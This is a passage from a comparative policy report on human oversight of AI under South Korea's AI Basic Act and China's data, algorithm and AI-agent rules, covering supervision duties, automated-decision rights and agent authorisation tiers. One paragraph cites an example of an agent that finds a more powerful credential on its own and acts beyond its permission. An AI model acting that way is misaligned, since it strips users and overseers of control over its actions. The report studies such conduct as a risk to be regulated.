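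Most of the uncertainty lies in the second part of the test. A program that marks weekly spelling quizzes is in a listed area, but a wrong mark does a child very little harm. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), the draft guideline on classification had companies weigh how essential the threatened right is, how far the system raises the risk to it, and the system's purpose, functions and context, including its benefits and social acceptability. The Ministry of Science and ICT gave a similar list when it presented the draft decree, and neither list set numerical thresholds. The ministry's factors were the area of use, the effect on fundamental rights, the severity and frequency of harm, and the features of the sector.

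A company must assess whether its own system is high-impact before putting it into use. If it is unsure, it may ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30 if it gives its reasons in writing. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that an expert committee may advise the ministry and that the courts make the final decision in a dispute. Because asking is voluntary, the ministry may never learn of a company that wrongly decides its system is not high-impact.

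### Whether a person's final say counts

In Vietnam, a bank can often take its credit model off the high-risk list by having an officer approve each loan. The Korean statute contains no such exemption. It covers "judgments or evaluations", and a person can use an evaluation to make a decision. None of the factors in the ministry's account of the decree concerns human involvement either.

A person's role can still count as part of the system's context. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a screening guide for companies, recommends recording "how the output is used in a real decision". The decree also requires impact assessments, which operators of high-impact systems must make an effort to carry out, to describe how people use the system. The ministry's example is recruiters who treat its output as a reference. Based on the published texts, a bank could argue that its officer's judgement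 lowers the risk, but not that her signature alone is decisive.

Press reports from early 2026 suggest that officials may give the human role far more weight than this. According to the reports, officials said that almost no existing service qualified as high-impact, apart from highly automated driving. That is hard to reconcile with a statute that names hiring and loan assessments, since South Korean companies already sell AI video interviews. The remark makes most sense if officials look mainly for systems that act without a person making the final decision, which would include driverless cars but exclude a hiring tool whose scores a recruiter reads.

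If that is the ministry's working rule, Korea in practice applies much the same test as Vietnam's list, and Korean companies have the same reason to add a person who approves every decision. But a remark to journalists is not legally binding, so a bank that relied on it would be at risk if a court based its reading on the word "evaluations" or if the ministry changed its position. The ministry has already revised its guidance quickly, releasing a classification guideline on 22 January 2026 and adopting a revised one on 29 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

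### Article 34 and the rules below it

Article 34(1) requires operators of high-impact AI to take six kinds of measures. The fourth reads in full "고영향 인공지능에 대한 사람의 관리·감독" ("human management and supervision of high-impact AI"). The other five are managing risks, preparing explanations of the system's results, protecting users, keeping documents, and doing anything further that the national AI committee decides.

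The statute requires only human *gwalli* (management or administration) and *gamdok* (supervision) of high-impact AI, which seems to call for someone to run the system as well as watch it. Unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, it does not mention stopping the system or overriding an output. English summaries can obscure how limited this duty is. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a duty to have "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision", but the word "intervention" comes from lower-level rules. The ministry's press release uses "Personnel Management and Supervision", which could be misread as a duty to manage staff.

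The decree, a ministry notice on operators' responsibilities, and guidelines rank below the Act, in that order. Article 27 of the decree adds that an operator must publish the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises the system, at its premises or on its website, and must keep evidence of its measures for five years. The article does not set qualifications for this person or give them any powers.

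Under the September 2025 draft notice, as summarized by Baker Botts, operators should define when and how people can intervene, be able to interrupt the system and roll it back, schedule inspections, and train staff. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*) turns these points into checklists and model forms.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Force |
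|---|---|---|
| Human management and supervision | Act, Article 34(1) | Binding |
| Publishing the supervisor's name and contact details | Decree, Article 27(1) | Binding |
| Keeping evidence for five years | Decree, Article 27(2) | Binding |
| Setting out when and how people may intervene | Draft notice; guideline | Recommended |
| Means to interrupt the system | Draft notice; guideline | Recommended |
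| Means to roll the system back | Draft notice; guideline's model form, under user protection | Recommended |
| Inspection schedule | Draft notice; guideline | Recommended |
| Training | Draft notice; guideline | Recommended |

The notice is easy to mistake for binding law because its provisions are phrased as commands. Under its article on risk management, for instance, operators "must" set up and run a plan. But Article 34(2) of the Act allows the minister only to issue the notice and *recommend* that operators comply with it. The guideline states in its introduction that it has no legal force. The decree is binding, since Article 34(1) obliges operators to carry out the measures as the decree prescribes. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* is therefore right about the guidelines but wrong about the decree when it describes them together as "interpretive rather than legally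 binding".

A cautious operator would follow the notice anyway. The minister can order a company to correct a breach of Article 34(1), and an inspector deciding whether anyone really supervises a system will probably use the ministry's own description of supervision. The company could reasonably argue that the decree requires a published name and a file of evidence, and that it has both. That argument is weaker if the person named has never looked at the system, because the decree refers to the person who manages and supervises it.

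### What the ministry expects a supervisor to do

The guideline lets operators choose between constant intervention and intervention only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk. It does not require round-the-clock monitoring. Operators can assign supervision to an existing employee alongside other work instead of hiring a specialist. The ministry wants them to define the supervisor's authority to step in immediately when something goes wrong, and the criteria for doing so.

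To help with that choice, the Ministry of Science and ICT borrows three arrangements from an international standard and a World Economic Forum guide. In the first, the system only assists and a person decides, as in medical diagnosis. In the second, the system decides alone, as when an airline's software predicts which spare parts to buy. In the third, the system decides while a person monitors the results and can intervene in the final decision, as a driver does with satellite navigation. The severity and likelihood of harm determine which arrangement is suitable.

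The section on supervision contains eight self-assessment questions, placed at the end of each topic. Developers check whether the system raises an alarm and requests human review when it behaves abnormally. The companies that run it check whether they can pause it, restart it or disable particular functions, and whether they have logs and other tools for working out what happened. Both check that a person can take control and restore the system, that somebody inspects it regularly, and that there is a procedure for handling problems the inspections find. The last two questions cover training, which developers should give to the companies that run their systems, and those companies should give to users. The accompanying text includes an emergency stop only as something operators may consider.

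None of the eight questions is about workload or automation bias, so a supervisor with 72 seconds per file could answer yes to all of them.

A subtler problem is that the guideline's examples mostly rely on the system to flag cases for human review. One is Britain's NHS Business Services Authority, which extracts data from about 54 million paper prescriptions and other documents a month and sends those below a set confidence level to a human reviewer. The model form for operators works similarly. A person steps in when the system's confidence is 85% and the threshold is 95%, or when the system reports that it cannot answer. This is sensible for smudged handwriting but much less useful against a credit model that refuses applicants from one postcode with high confidence, because none of those files would reach a person. Only the regular inspections might reveal the pattern, and only if the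 inspector looks for it. The form's example of a monthly inspection checks for drift, a decline in the model's performance over time, which would not reveal a bias that was there from the start.

### Who has to provide the supervisor

The Act puts its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". Developers make and supply AI, while "AI-using business operators" use a developer's AI to offer products or services. A "user" receives such a product or service and has no duties under Article 34. The Act also defines an affected person as someone whose life, safety or fundamental rights are significantly affected by the product or service.

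These categories don't match the EU's provider and deployer. An employer that buys an AI interview tool and screens its own applicants is a deployer in the EU's sense, but in Korea it might be only a user. The ministry's guideline describes how the Korean company Genesis Lab surveys the users of its video interview system, and counts both applicants and client companies' recruiters as users. If the employer is only a user, Genesis Lab has to provide the human supervision and the employer that rejects the applicant does not. But according to another answer in the guideline, a company that buys a system and "simply operates" it still needs a plan for the risks of operation, which suggests that it is an AI-using operator. It is therefore unclear whether the duty reaches the organisation that makes the decision.

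Article 27(3) of the decree treats a company that is clearly an AI-using operator as having dealt with risk management, explanations and user protection if the developer has already done so and the company makes no major change to the system's functions. This does not extend to human supervision, so each company offering the service has to supply its own supervisor. The distinction is one of the better-drafted parts of the decree, because a developer can write one risk plan for all its customers, but its engineers would be badly placed to judge a bank's loan application.

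An operator can also comply through equivalent measures it has already taken under another law, if that law is listed in an annex to the decree. The ministry gave the law on digital medical products as an example.

### A loan model, from classification to supervision

For example, a bank in Seoul might license a scoring model and let it refuse small loans automatically. Loan assessment is a listed area, so the bank moves to the second part of the test. The refusals affect people's finances, they happen thousands of times a year, and nobody checks them, so the bank should conclude that the model is high-impact. It doesn't need the ministry to confirm this before it starts on its duties, the first of which is to notify applicants that the service uses high-impact AI.

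The bank is fairly clearly an AI-using operator, because it uses a developer's AI to offer a service to its customers. It can rely on the developer's risk plan, explanations and user protection as long as it doesn't change the model's functions. If it had built the scoring service itself on a general-purpose language model, it would count as a developer under the guideline and would have to do all of this work.

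The bank then appoints a credit officer as supervisor and publishes her name and telephone number on its website. Vietnam's AI law has no similar provision. A refused applicant can find out who is responsible for the system and call her, but neither the Act nor the decree requires her to reconsider the application. The bank also keeps evidence of its measures for five years. The detailed binding rules do not require it to do anything more.

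If the bank follows the guideline, the officer gets considerably more authority and support. The bank writes down when she must step in, for example when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. She can pause the model, or switch off automatic refusals while approvals continue. She sees the model's logs and checks its performance every month, and the developer trains her on its typical errors. The model form also suggests that a person approve any transaction of 1 billion won or more, which is far more than our applicant has requested.

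One example in the form would directly help a loan applicant. It describes a system that sends predictions with serious consequences for users, "such as loan approval or refusal", to a queue for senior review and suspends the model's action until a human expert approves. However, this is only sample text that a company may copy into a voluntary form. If officials do look for systems that decide alone, a bank that adopted this process could argue that its model was no longer high-impact.

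If the applicant objects to being refused, the guideline calls for a procedure in which either a human expert re-examines the decision or staff explain its basis from the logs. Either seems to be enough, so she might get an explanation without human review. The Act gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, where this is technically and reasonably possible. She has to rely on an older statute for a right to challenge the decision.

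### Refusing a fully automated decision

Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has given people rights against decisions that fully automated systems make using their personal data. According to Hwawoo's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024), people may refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, and may demand an explanation. The data protection commission then drafted detailed standards for how organisations should handle refusals, explanations and requests for review.

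When someone refuses a decision, the organisation must stop applying it or take a step such as processing the case again with human involvement, unless it has a good reason not to. A rejected job applicant could therefore have a person review her application, which the AI Basic Act does not guarantee. The duty falls on whoever handles the personal data, so an employer cannot avoid it by arguing that it only uses somebody else's AI.

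But the right to refuse has large exceptions. It does not apply where the person consented to the processing, where a law specifically provides for it, or where it is necessary for a contract or for steps the person requested before entering one. Most job and loan applications could fall under the contract exception, and the applicant could then only demand an explanation. The GDPR, by contrast, keeps human intervention available in contract cases. Even where the Korean right applies, the decision stands until the person refuses it.

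Article 37-2 covers only "fully automated" decisions, so real human involvement takes a decision outside it. An employer therefore benefits in two ways from having a recruiter confirm every rejection: applicants lose the right to refuse the decision, and the ministry may be less inclined to classify the system as high-impact. This is a fair exchange for applicants only if the recruiter reads each file properly.

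### Too narrow or too vague

Korean civil society groups criticised the draft decree in November 2025 as "virtually non-existent" regulation, while industry representatives warned that it would harm the country's competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). A report on AI in Korea from APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, objects to the narrow scope of the high-impact rules, the lack of prohibited uses, and the weak rights and remedies for affected people.

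Industry groups complained about the same definition for nearly the opposite reason. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the Act's broad definitions "sweep in ordinary tools". CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, wanted more precise definitions and had serious concerns about how the draft decree determined which systems were high-impact. BSA, the software industry's alliance, also asked for more detail and guidance in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025) so that companies could comply predictably.

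The ministry more or less accepted the criticism that its requirements were weak, but defended the choice. In November 2025 it said that it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating" and had kept requirements to the necessary minimum in view of international trends and the growth of Korean industry. It offered companies guidelines, criteria drawn up with the ministry responsible for each sector, the 30-day confirmation procedure, a support centre, and at least a year without fines.

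The industry's and civil society groups' complaints are compatible. The Act's list of areas is fairly long, which gives companies reason to worry. But its threshold, a "significant" impact, has no fixed meaning, so the ministry can make the high-impact category almost as small as it likes. If the press reports are accurate, the ministry has made it very small, as the civil society groups predicted. The industry's complaint still stands, because a company planning a product for 2028 cannot be sure that officials will still interpret the threshold this way.

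ITIF and APC disagree less about supervision than they seem to. ITIF objects that the Act burdens companies with "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight", and APC objects that it does too little for the people affected. An applicant refused by a bank might agree with both, because the decree requires the bank to publish the supervisor's telephone number but does not require anyone to check whether the supervisor has ever caught a mistake.

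## China: from refusing automated decisions to the user's final say over agents

China has no single AI statute. Its provisions on human control are spread across the legislature's laws on personal data and cybersecurity and ministries' rules for particular kinds of AI product, which differ greatly in legal weight. In its 2026 legislative plan, the State Council, China's central government, called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

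| Instrument | Date | Who can exercise control | Binding on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | In force 1 November 2021 | Affected person | Yes |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | In force 1 March 2022 | User; provider's staff | Yes |
| AI ethics review measures | 2026 | Ethics committee | Yes |
| Measures on human-like AI services | In force 15 July 2026 | Mainly the provider | Yes |
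| Implementation Opinions on AI agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | User, in principle | No |
| Notice on devices with preinstalled agents | Issued 6 November 2026 | Ministry; app developers | Yes, through device licences |

The oldest of these rules gives a power to the person affected by a decision, while the Opinions on agents give the final say to the user who deployed the agent. When a bank uses an agent to handle loans, the user is the bank and the person affected is the loan applicant.

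### Refusing a decision made by machine alone

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers decisions that a computer program makes by analysing a person's habits, interests, health, finances or credit. Under its third paragraph, a person whose rights and interests are majorly affected by such a decision may demand an explanation and refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone ("有权拒绝个人信息处理者仅通过自动化决策的方式作出决定").

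On paper, this gives a loan applicant a stronger right to refuse than she has in Korea, where she loses that right if she consented or if the decision is necessary for a contract. The Chinese paragraph has no such exceptions, so a bank in Shanghai can't dismiss her refusal because she ticked a box agreeing to automated scoring.

Article 24 is less clear about what she gets after refusing. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't mention human intervention or a right to contest the decision. It only lets her refuse a solely automated decision, so the bank must either involve a person or make no decision, which leaves her without a loan. The article also sets no standard for how much that person must do, so a careful loan officer might read the file again, while a careless one could click "refuse" based on the same score.

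The 2020 version of GB/T 35273, a national standard on personal information security, calls on organisations to offer a complaints channel for automated decisions and to support human review (人工复核) of the results. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so organisations don't break the law by ignoring it.

The statute also requires an organisation to assess the effects on people before it uses automated decision-making, and to keep a record of the assessment for at least three years. An inspector could therefore find out whether the bank considered involving a person in its decisions, even if no applicant had complained.

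### Switching off a feed, and editing it

Four central bodies issued the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which cover personalised feeds, search results, rankings and systems that assign orders to couriers. Article 17 requires providers to offer either an option that doesn't depend on personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn the recommendations off. If a user turns them off, the provider must stop providing them at once (立即停止). Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags that the system uses to describe them.

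This gives ordinary users a power to intervene, which Vietnam's AI law and Korea's AI Basic Act do not. The power suits a video feed, because a user loses little by turning the feed off. It doesn't help a courier. Even if she could turn off the system that sends her orders, she would lose her income by doing so. Article 20 instead requires platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when they design such systems, but it gives couriers no power to stop or override them.

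Article 11 of the same provisions uses "human intervention" (人工干预) in a different sense. Providers must set up mechanisms for human intervention and user choice, and must actively show information that fits "mainstream values" on home pages, trending lists and pop-ups. Here, platform staff intervene to keep the platform's output in line with public policy. Users who dislike what the staff promote can turn off personalisation but cannot overrule their decisions.

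### Ethics committees and conversations in a crisis

The plainest Chinese description of human control is in the non-binding ethical norms for AI that a government-appointed expert committee published in September 2021. Under the norms, people may decline an AI service, leave an interaction whenever they like, and halt the system at any time (有权随时中止人工智能系统的运行). The aim was to keep AI "始终处于人类控制之下" (always under human control). The power to halt a bank's model would be of little use to a loan applicant, and the norms don't explain how far "people" extends beyond the person using the system.

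The heading of that norm, 可控可信 (controllable and trustworthy), reappears in the rules on ethics review, where a committee applies it. General measures from 2023 require organisations to submit ethically sensitive research to an ethics committee, and require outside experts to re-examine some kinds of project. One kind is "具有高度自主能力的自动化决策系统" (automated decision systems with a high degree of autonomy) that developers intend for settings with safety or health risks. The 2026 measures adapt this procedure to AI and keep controllability among their principles.

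A committee can send back a project whose engineers have no plan for stopping the system. This is useful because a stop function is much easier to build in at the start than to add later. But reviewing the design doesn't give the officer who will run the system, or the people it affects, any control over the system.

The measures on human-like AI services cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 that required an unusually literal form of intervention. If a user clearly threatened suicide or self-harm, the draft required the provider to have a person take over the conversation (由人工接管对话) and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

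The draft thus specified when a person had to act, which very few rules on human control do. Complying would also have been expensive, because a companion service with millions of users would have needed trained staff throughout the night. Those staff would have had to read extremely private conversations.

The final measures appear to have replaced the requirement that a person take over the conversation with a more general duty to step in with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. If so, a provider could comply with an automated message, a hotline number and a call to a parent, without any person joining the conversation. English accounts of the draft still circulate, so a company should check the final Chinese text before treating the takeover as a current duty.

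### The Opinions on AI agents

In October 2025, DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), a guide to Chinese terms for agentic AI, described specific regulation of agents as "nascent". On 8 May 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, jointly issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains that they were issued because agents' high degree of autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised operations (越权操作) and loss of control over their behaviour (行为失控).

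The Chinese text, in a bilingual edition from the newsletter Sinocism, defines an agent as "具备自主感知、记忆、决策、交互与执行能力的智能系统" (an intelligent system with autonomous capabilities of perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution). Because the list uses "and", a system presumably needs all five capabilities. A model that only scores applications would fall outside the definition, but a system that also collected the applicant's documents, asked her for a missing payslip and sent the refusal would probably fall within it.

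### Three tiers of decision

Item 6 of the Opinions calls for clear boundaries between decisions "reserved exclusively for users", "decisions requiring user authorization" and "autonomous agent decisions", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. A user arranging a flight to Shanghai could encounter all three kinds of decision.

**User-only decisions** are those an agent may not make even with the user's permission. Confirming the traveller's identity or entering a payment password could be examples. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, voluntarily set this limit for its Doubao phone agent before the Opinions existed. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that the agent does not act for the user on payments or identity verification.

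**Authorised decisions** are those an agent may make once the user has agreed. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book a flight to Shanghai for at most 5,000 yuan. The agent may pick and order a flight at 4,200 yuan, but it has to go back to the user if the cheapest seat costs 5,600.

**Autonomous decisions** need no specific permission. For example, the agent might decide which airlines to search first or whether to compare prices by departure time. According to the commentary, requiring users to approve each of these steps would only train them to click "allow" without thinking.

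The Opinions don't assign any of these decisions to a tier. Item 6 requires somebody to draw the boundaries and specify the permissions, but contains no list, threshold or test. One company could treat payment as a user-only decision and another could treat it as an authorised decision, and both could claim to follow the Opinions. The tiers would be far more useful with even a short list of decisions that must stay with the user, such as transferring more than a certain amount or deleting files that have no backup.

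Item 6 also leaves open how specific the user's authorisation must be. A tap on "I agree" when setting up a phone might be enough, or each purchase might need a separate confirmation. If the tap is enough, the authorised tier would barely differ from the autonomous one. Ji Wenchao (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, argues for letting agents act on the user's authorisation, but concedes that one general authorisation may not match what a particular task involves, and that the parties may later struggle to establish what the user agreed to.

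### The right to know and the final say

Users also keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, which Geopolitechs translates as "the ultimate decision-making authority" and China Policy as "final decision authority". The phrase probably means a standing power to intervene in what the agent is doing and override its decisions. It can't mean that the user approves each autonomous action beforehand, because the action would then belong in the authorised tier.

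On that reading, the user's final say is most useful when an action is easy to undo. She can remove a wrong flight that the agent has put in a shopping basket, but her say comes too late if it has already emailed her resignation to her employer. A sensible designer would therefore let an agent act alone only where the user can reverse the result, and would tell her about the action in time to do so. The Opinions contain neither condition, although both follow fairly naturally from giving the user the final say.

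Geopolitechs compares this part of the document to European discussions of "meaningful human control". The comparison holds for two of the usual conditions, authority and information, because users have the final say and a right to know. Item 6 doesn't address the user's competence or time. This omission is understandable in a rule about consumers, since nobody can require them to take training, but designers could still help by summarising what an agent did in a few lines instead of a log of 300 entries.

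A further sentence limits the agent to what the user has authorised. 东方财富网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a People's Daily Online report carried by a financial portal, describes the kind of failure this limit addresses. In November 2026 the China Industrial Internet Research Institute listed overstepping among ten risks from agents. In its example, an agent lacks permission for the next step, finds a more powerful credential by itself, and carries on without asking. The agent might then delete something important with no record of approval.

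The limit on authorisation is the easiest part of item 6 to verify and enforce. An engineer can test whether an agent ever exceeds a 5,000-yuan budget, and can block the excess payment outside the model, so compliance doesn't depend on what the agent decides. According to 虎嗅网, Alibaba Cloud already sells a gateway that intercepts an agent's calls to outside tools and checks each against a policy before letting it through.

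### The user is often not the person affected

All of these powers belong to the user. When people use agents for their own errands, a mistake usually harms the user, but in many of the 19 fields where the Opinions promote agents, it will often harm someone else.

In finance, for example, the Chinese text calls for agents that improve the detection of risk in credit approval (信贷审批), transaction monitoring and account security, a passage repeated in 华龙网's article on banks, *银行智能体守牢风险底线* (2026). Item 6 would give the bank, as the agent's user, the right to know what the agent did and the power to decide otherwise. It would give neither to an applicant the agent rejected, who would have to rely on Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which the agencies did not extend.

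The Opinions use more cautious wording for government offices and courts. They call for agents for "assisted administrative approval" and "judicial assistance", which suggests that an official or a judge still decides. Shanghai has made this explicit in one field, the supervision of government procurement. 虎嗅网 reports that the city's trial rules treat agents as auxiliary tools, bar them from replacing the body with legal authority to decide, and keep human review. These rules protect the official's authority, but they benefit a company that loses a contract only if the official actually examines the agent's findings.

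### Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors

Item 11 would divide agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' self-assessment, information reports, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

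The document doesn't name the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs reasonably expects stricter treatment for agents in finance, medical diagnosis, government approvals, the courts and public security. Item 3 is a better clue because it supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. That list omits finance, so a bank can't yet tell whether its loan agent will need a filing.

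Companies already know the filing process from the 2022 provisions, which require providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service. The regulator learns from a filing that a system exists and roughly how it works, but filing doesn't by itself give anyone the ability to stop the system.

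The Opinions leave the content of the tests to later standards. Testing could do more for human control if it included stopping an agent halfway through a task, or checking whether the agent requests approval before exceeding a budget.

Recall is the hardest of the three to picture because an agent, unlike a car, may be software on a server that the provider can switch off for everyone in a minute. For an agent on a phone or in a robot, recall could mean forcing an update, removing the agent or taking the device back. The provider and the regulator carry out the recall, and a user who wants to keep the agent has no final say.

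### Whether the Opinions bind companies

The Opinions have no start date. Some English-language accounts mistakenly describe them as enforceable from 15 July 2026, the date the measures on human-like services took effect.

The Opinions also set no fines. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties, and the Opinions are none of these. The term in their Chinese title is 实施意见, literally "implementation opinions". In the official classification of government documents, an 意见 (opinion) sets out views on an important matter and ways to handle it. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines" in English, which conveys their force better than the literal translation.

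The content supports the same conclusion. Item 11 assigns its tasks to regulators, and the closing part tasks the three issuing bodies with coordinating with other authorities, refining supporting policies and monitoring progress. Many of the other items use the verbs "explore", "encourage" or "support". Even the sentences in item 6 that sound like commands, such as the one about not exceeding the user's authorisation, specify no addressee, deadline or penalty.

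According to China Policy's summary, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, describes the Opinions as a supporting measure for the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027. Wang thinks the Opinions are meant for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the major platforms, which need rules for pilots and testing. Wang expects legislation to settle the common legal issues later.

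The Opinions therefore direct agencies to make rules, and do not themselves create duties that a court or inspector could enforce against a private company. A company that ignores them still takes a risk, because the same agencies administer binding laws on data, algorithms and telecoms equipment. An official deciding whether an agent's data collection was "necessary" may well consider whether it stayed within the user's authorisation. State-owned enterprises have even less choice, since the state can instruct them as their owner.

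### What the agencies did next

Most of what followed was also voluntary. Seven national standards published in the first half of 2026 cover how agents connect with one another, including identity codes and how they call tools. In July, the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a practice guide on deploying agents securely. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, 私隱專員公署 (2026), used the guide for a safety checklist in August. A new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September and, according to 虎嗅网, treats agent risks as a separate category, covering each stage from design to retirement.

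People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, launched a self-discipline pact on agents in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Item 13 of the Opinions had encouraged such a pact. Companies that make agents may well agree on workable technical rules, but they have little reason to agree on strict ones.

The first follow-up to the Opinions backed by a legal requirement came on 6 November, when MIIT published a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with preinstalled agents. The notice uses the same definition of an agent as the Opinions. Neither document is a law, but Chinese law already requires a network access licence for telecoms devices. MIIT runs the licensing, so a manufacturer has to pass the tests to sell its phone.

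National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reproduces some of the notice's wording. During licensing, devices *must* (须) be checked to confirm that the agent works properly with the hardware, and assessed for fraud risks. Manufacturers *shall* (应当) keep the device consistent with the version the ministry licensed, report major changes and have the changed device tested. Agents should carry a unique identity code based on the national standards, which makes it easier to find out whose agent did what.

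A manufacturer must also give MIIT a plan before it upgrades an agent on devices already in use. The plan must cover timing, scale, the users involved and safeguards, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News report. Experts then evaluate the upgrade before the company may offer it generally. This makes sense because an update can give an agent new abilities overnight without visibly changing the phone.

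Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the notice tells companies to better manage permissions, user rights and task execution, among other things. None of the published accounts mentions a stop button, a log that the user can read, or a list of decisions that only the user may make. Six months after the Opinions, the tiers in item 6 therefore still lack the boundaries they need to be usable.

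### When an app refuses the user's agent

One rule in the notice limits the user's final say. App stores must get developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents operate their apps. Without that declaration, an agent may not force access to the app. Even if a user authorises her agent to order dinner through a delivery app, the app's developer can refuse to let the agent use it.

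This conflicts with the position Ji took a month earlier. Some Chinese courts have required "dual authorisation" (双重授权), meaning consent from both the user and the platform, before another company may collect the platform's data. Ji argues that these rulings concerned unfair competition in particular cases, and that the requirement should not become a general precondition for agents. Under the data protection statutes, the relevant consent is that of the person concerned, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, prohibits obtaining data by improper means such as fraud or evading technical safeguards. On this view, it would be strange if a user could lawfully press a button herself but not have her agent press it.

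Ji also relies on two foreign cases. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, reasoning that the user was the one accessing Amazon. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp. Neither decision has legal force in China, as Ji accepts, and the Commission's case was more about market power than control.

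Platforms have a stronger case for blocking agents than the comparison with a person pressing a button suggests. A million agents might press a button every second that a person would press twice a day, and a bank that lets an unknown agent into its app may have to deal with the resulting fraud. WeChat and some banking apps blocked ByteDance's phone agent when it appeared. Security and keeping users' data from a competitor were both plausible reasons, and the notice as reported doesn't require a developer to give any reason for refusing.

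The notice gives users only a limited final say. A user can stop her agent or reject its decisions, but she isn't entitled to have it carry out her own, because the app developer, the payment company and the phone maker can each refuse. 中金在线's *中经评论：划界立规引导AI健康发展* (2026), an Economic Daily commentary, presents the developers' declaration as a protection for users' right to know and choose. The declaration does help users know which apps will work with an agent, but it lets developers, rather than users, choose whether an app will.

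### Two meanings of "controllable"

Chinese documents on AI often use the word 可控 (controllable), which has two meanings that English translations tend to merge. It can mean that the person using a system can direct and stop it. It can also mean that the state, or a provider answering to the state, can keep the system within legal and political limits.

Item 6, the 2021 ethical norms and the right to turn off a recommendation feed all treat human control as control by the user. Under each, a company could fall short just because the user couldn't stop its product, even if the product broke no other rule.

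The general principle of the Opinions, 安全可控 (safe and controllable), mostly concerns control by the state and the provider. The sentence that introduces it makes the safety, reliability and trustworthiness of agents a baseline requirement and aims to guard against systemic risks (系统性风险), but doesn't mention users. Item 2 calls for tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour (非合规行为). An agent can be non-compliant even when it does what its user wants, and the provider then intervenes against the user's wishes.

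State control also extends to who owns and builds the technology. Just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the government's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy. Geopolitechs finds that the Opinions' passages on open-source chips and domestic software strongly emphasize "indigenous controllability". Using only Chinese components would make a phone agent more controllable in this sense without making it easier for its owner to stop.

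Some phrases are vague about who has control, perhaps deliberately. MIIT officials described the November notice as a way to guide AI towards being "为人所用、为人服务、为人所控" (used by people, serving people and controlled by people). The word 人 could mean the individual phone user or people in general, whom the authorities claim to represent. In practice the notice leans towards the second meaning, because most of its specific duties are owed to the ministry, through licences, upgrade plans and expert evaluations.

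The two kinds of control often support each other. A user can hardly stop an agent that has no working permission system, and a regulator can test that system before sale, which she could never do alone. The identity code would help both the police and a customer who wants her money back. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated because people can impose hard limits, such as spending ceilings, quotas of computing power and shutdown mechanisms. A user can set the spending ceiling on her own agent, while the company that runs the servers sets the computing quota.

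Item 6 opens by stating that the three tiers and the user's final say apply "under the premise of complying with laws, regulations, social morality, and ethical norms", so these requirements take priority when they conflict with the user's decision. If a user tells her agent to collect posts on a subject that the censors have restricted, the provider must block it, and she can't override the block. Every country makes a user's wishes subject to the law, but "social morality" is much wider than law, and in China the authorities and the platforms decide what it covers.

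## Brazil: supervision by operators and review for affected people

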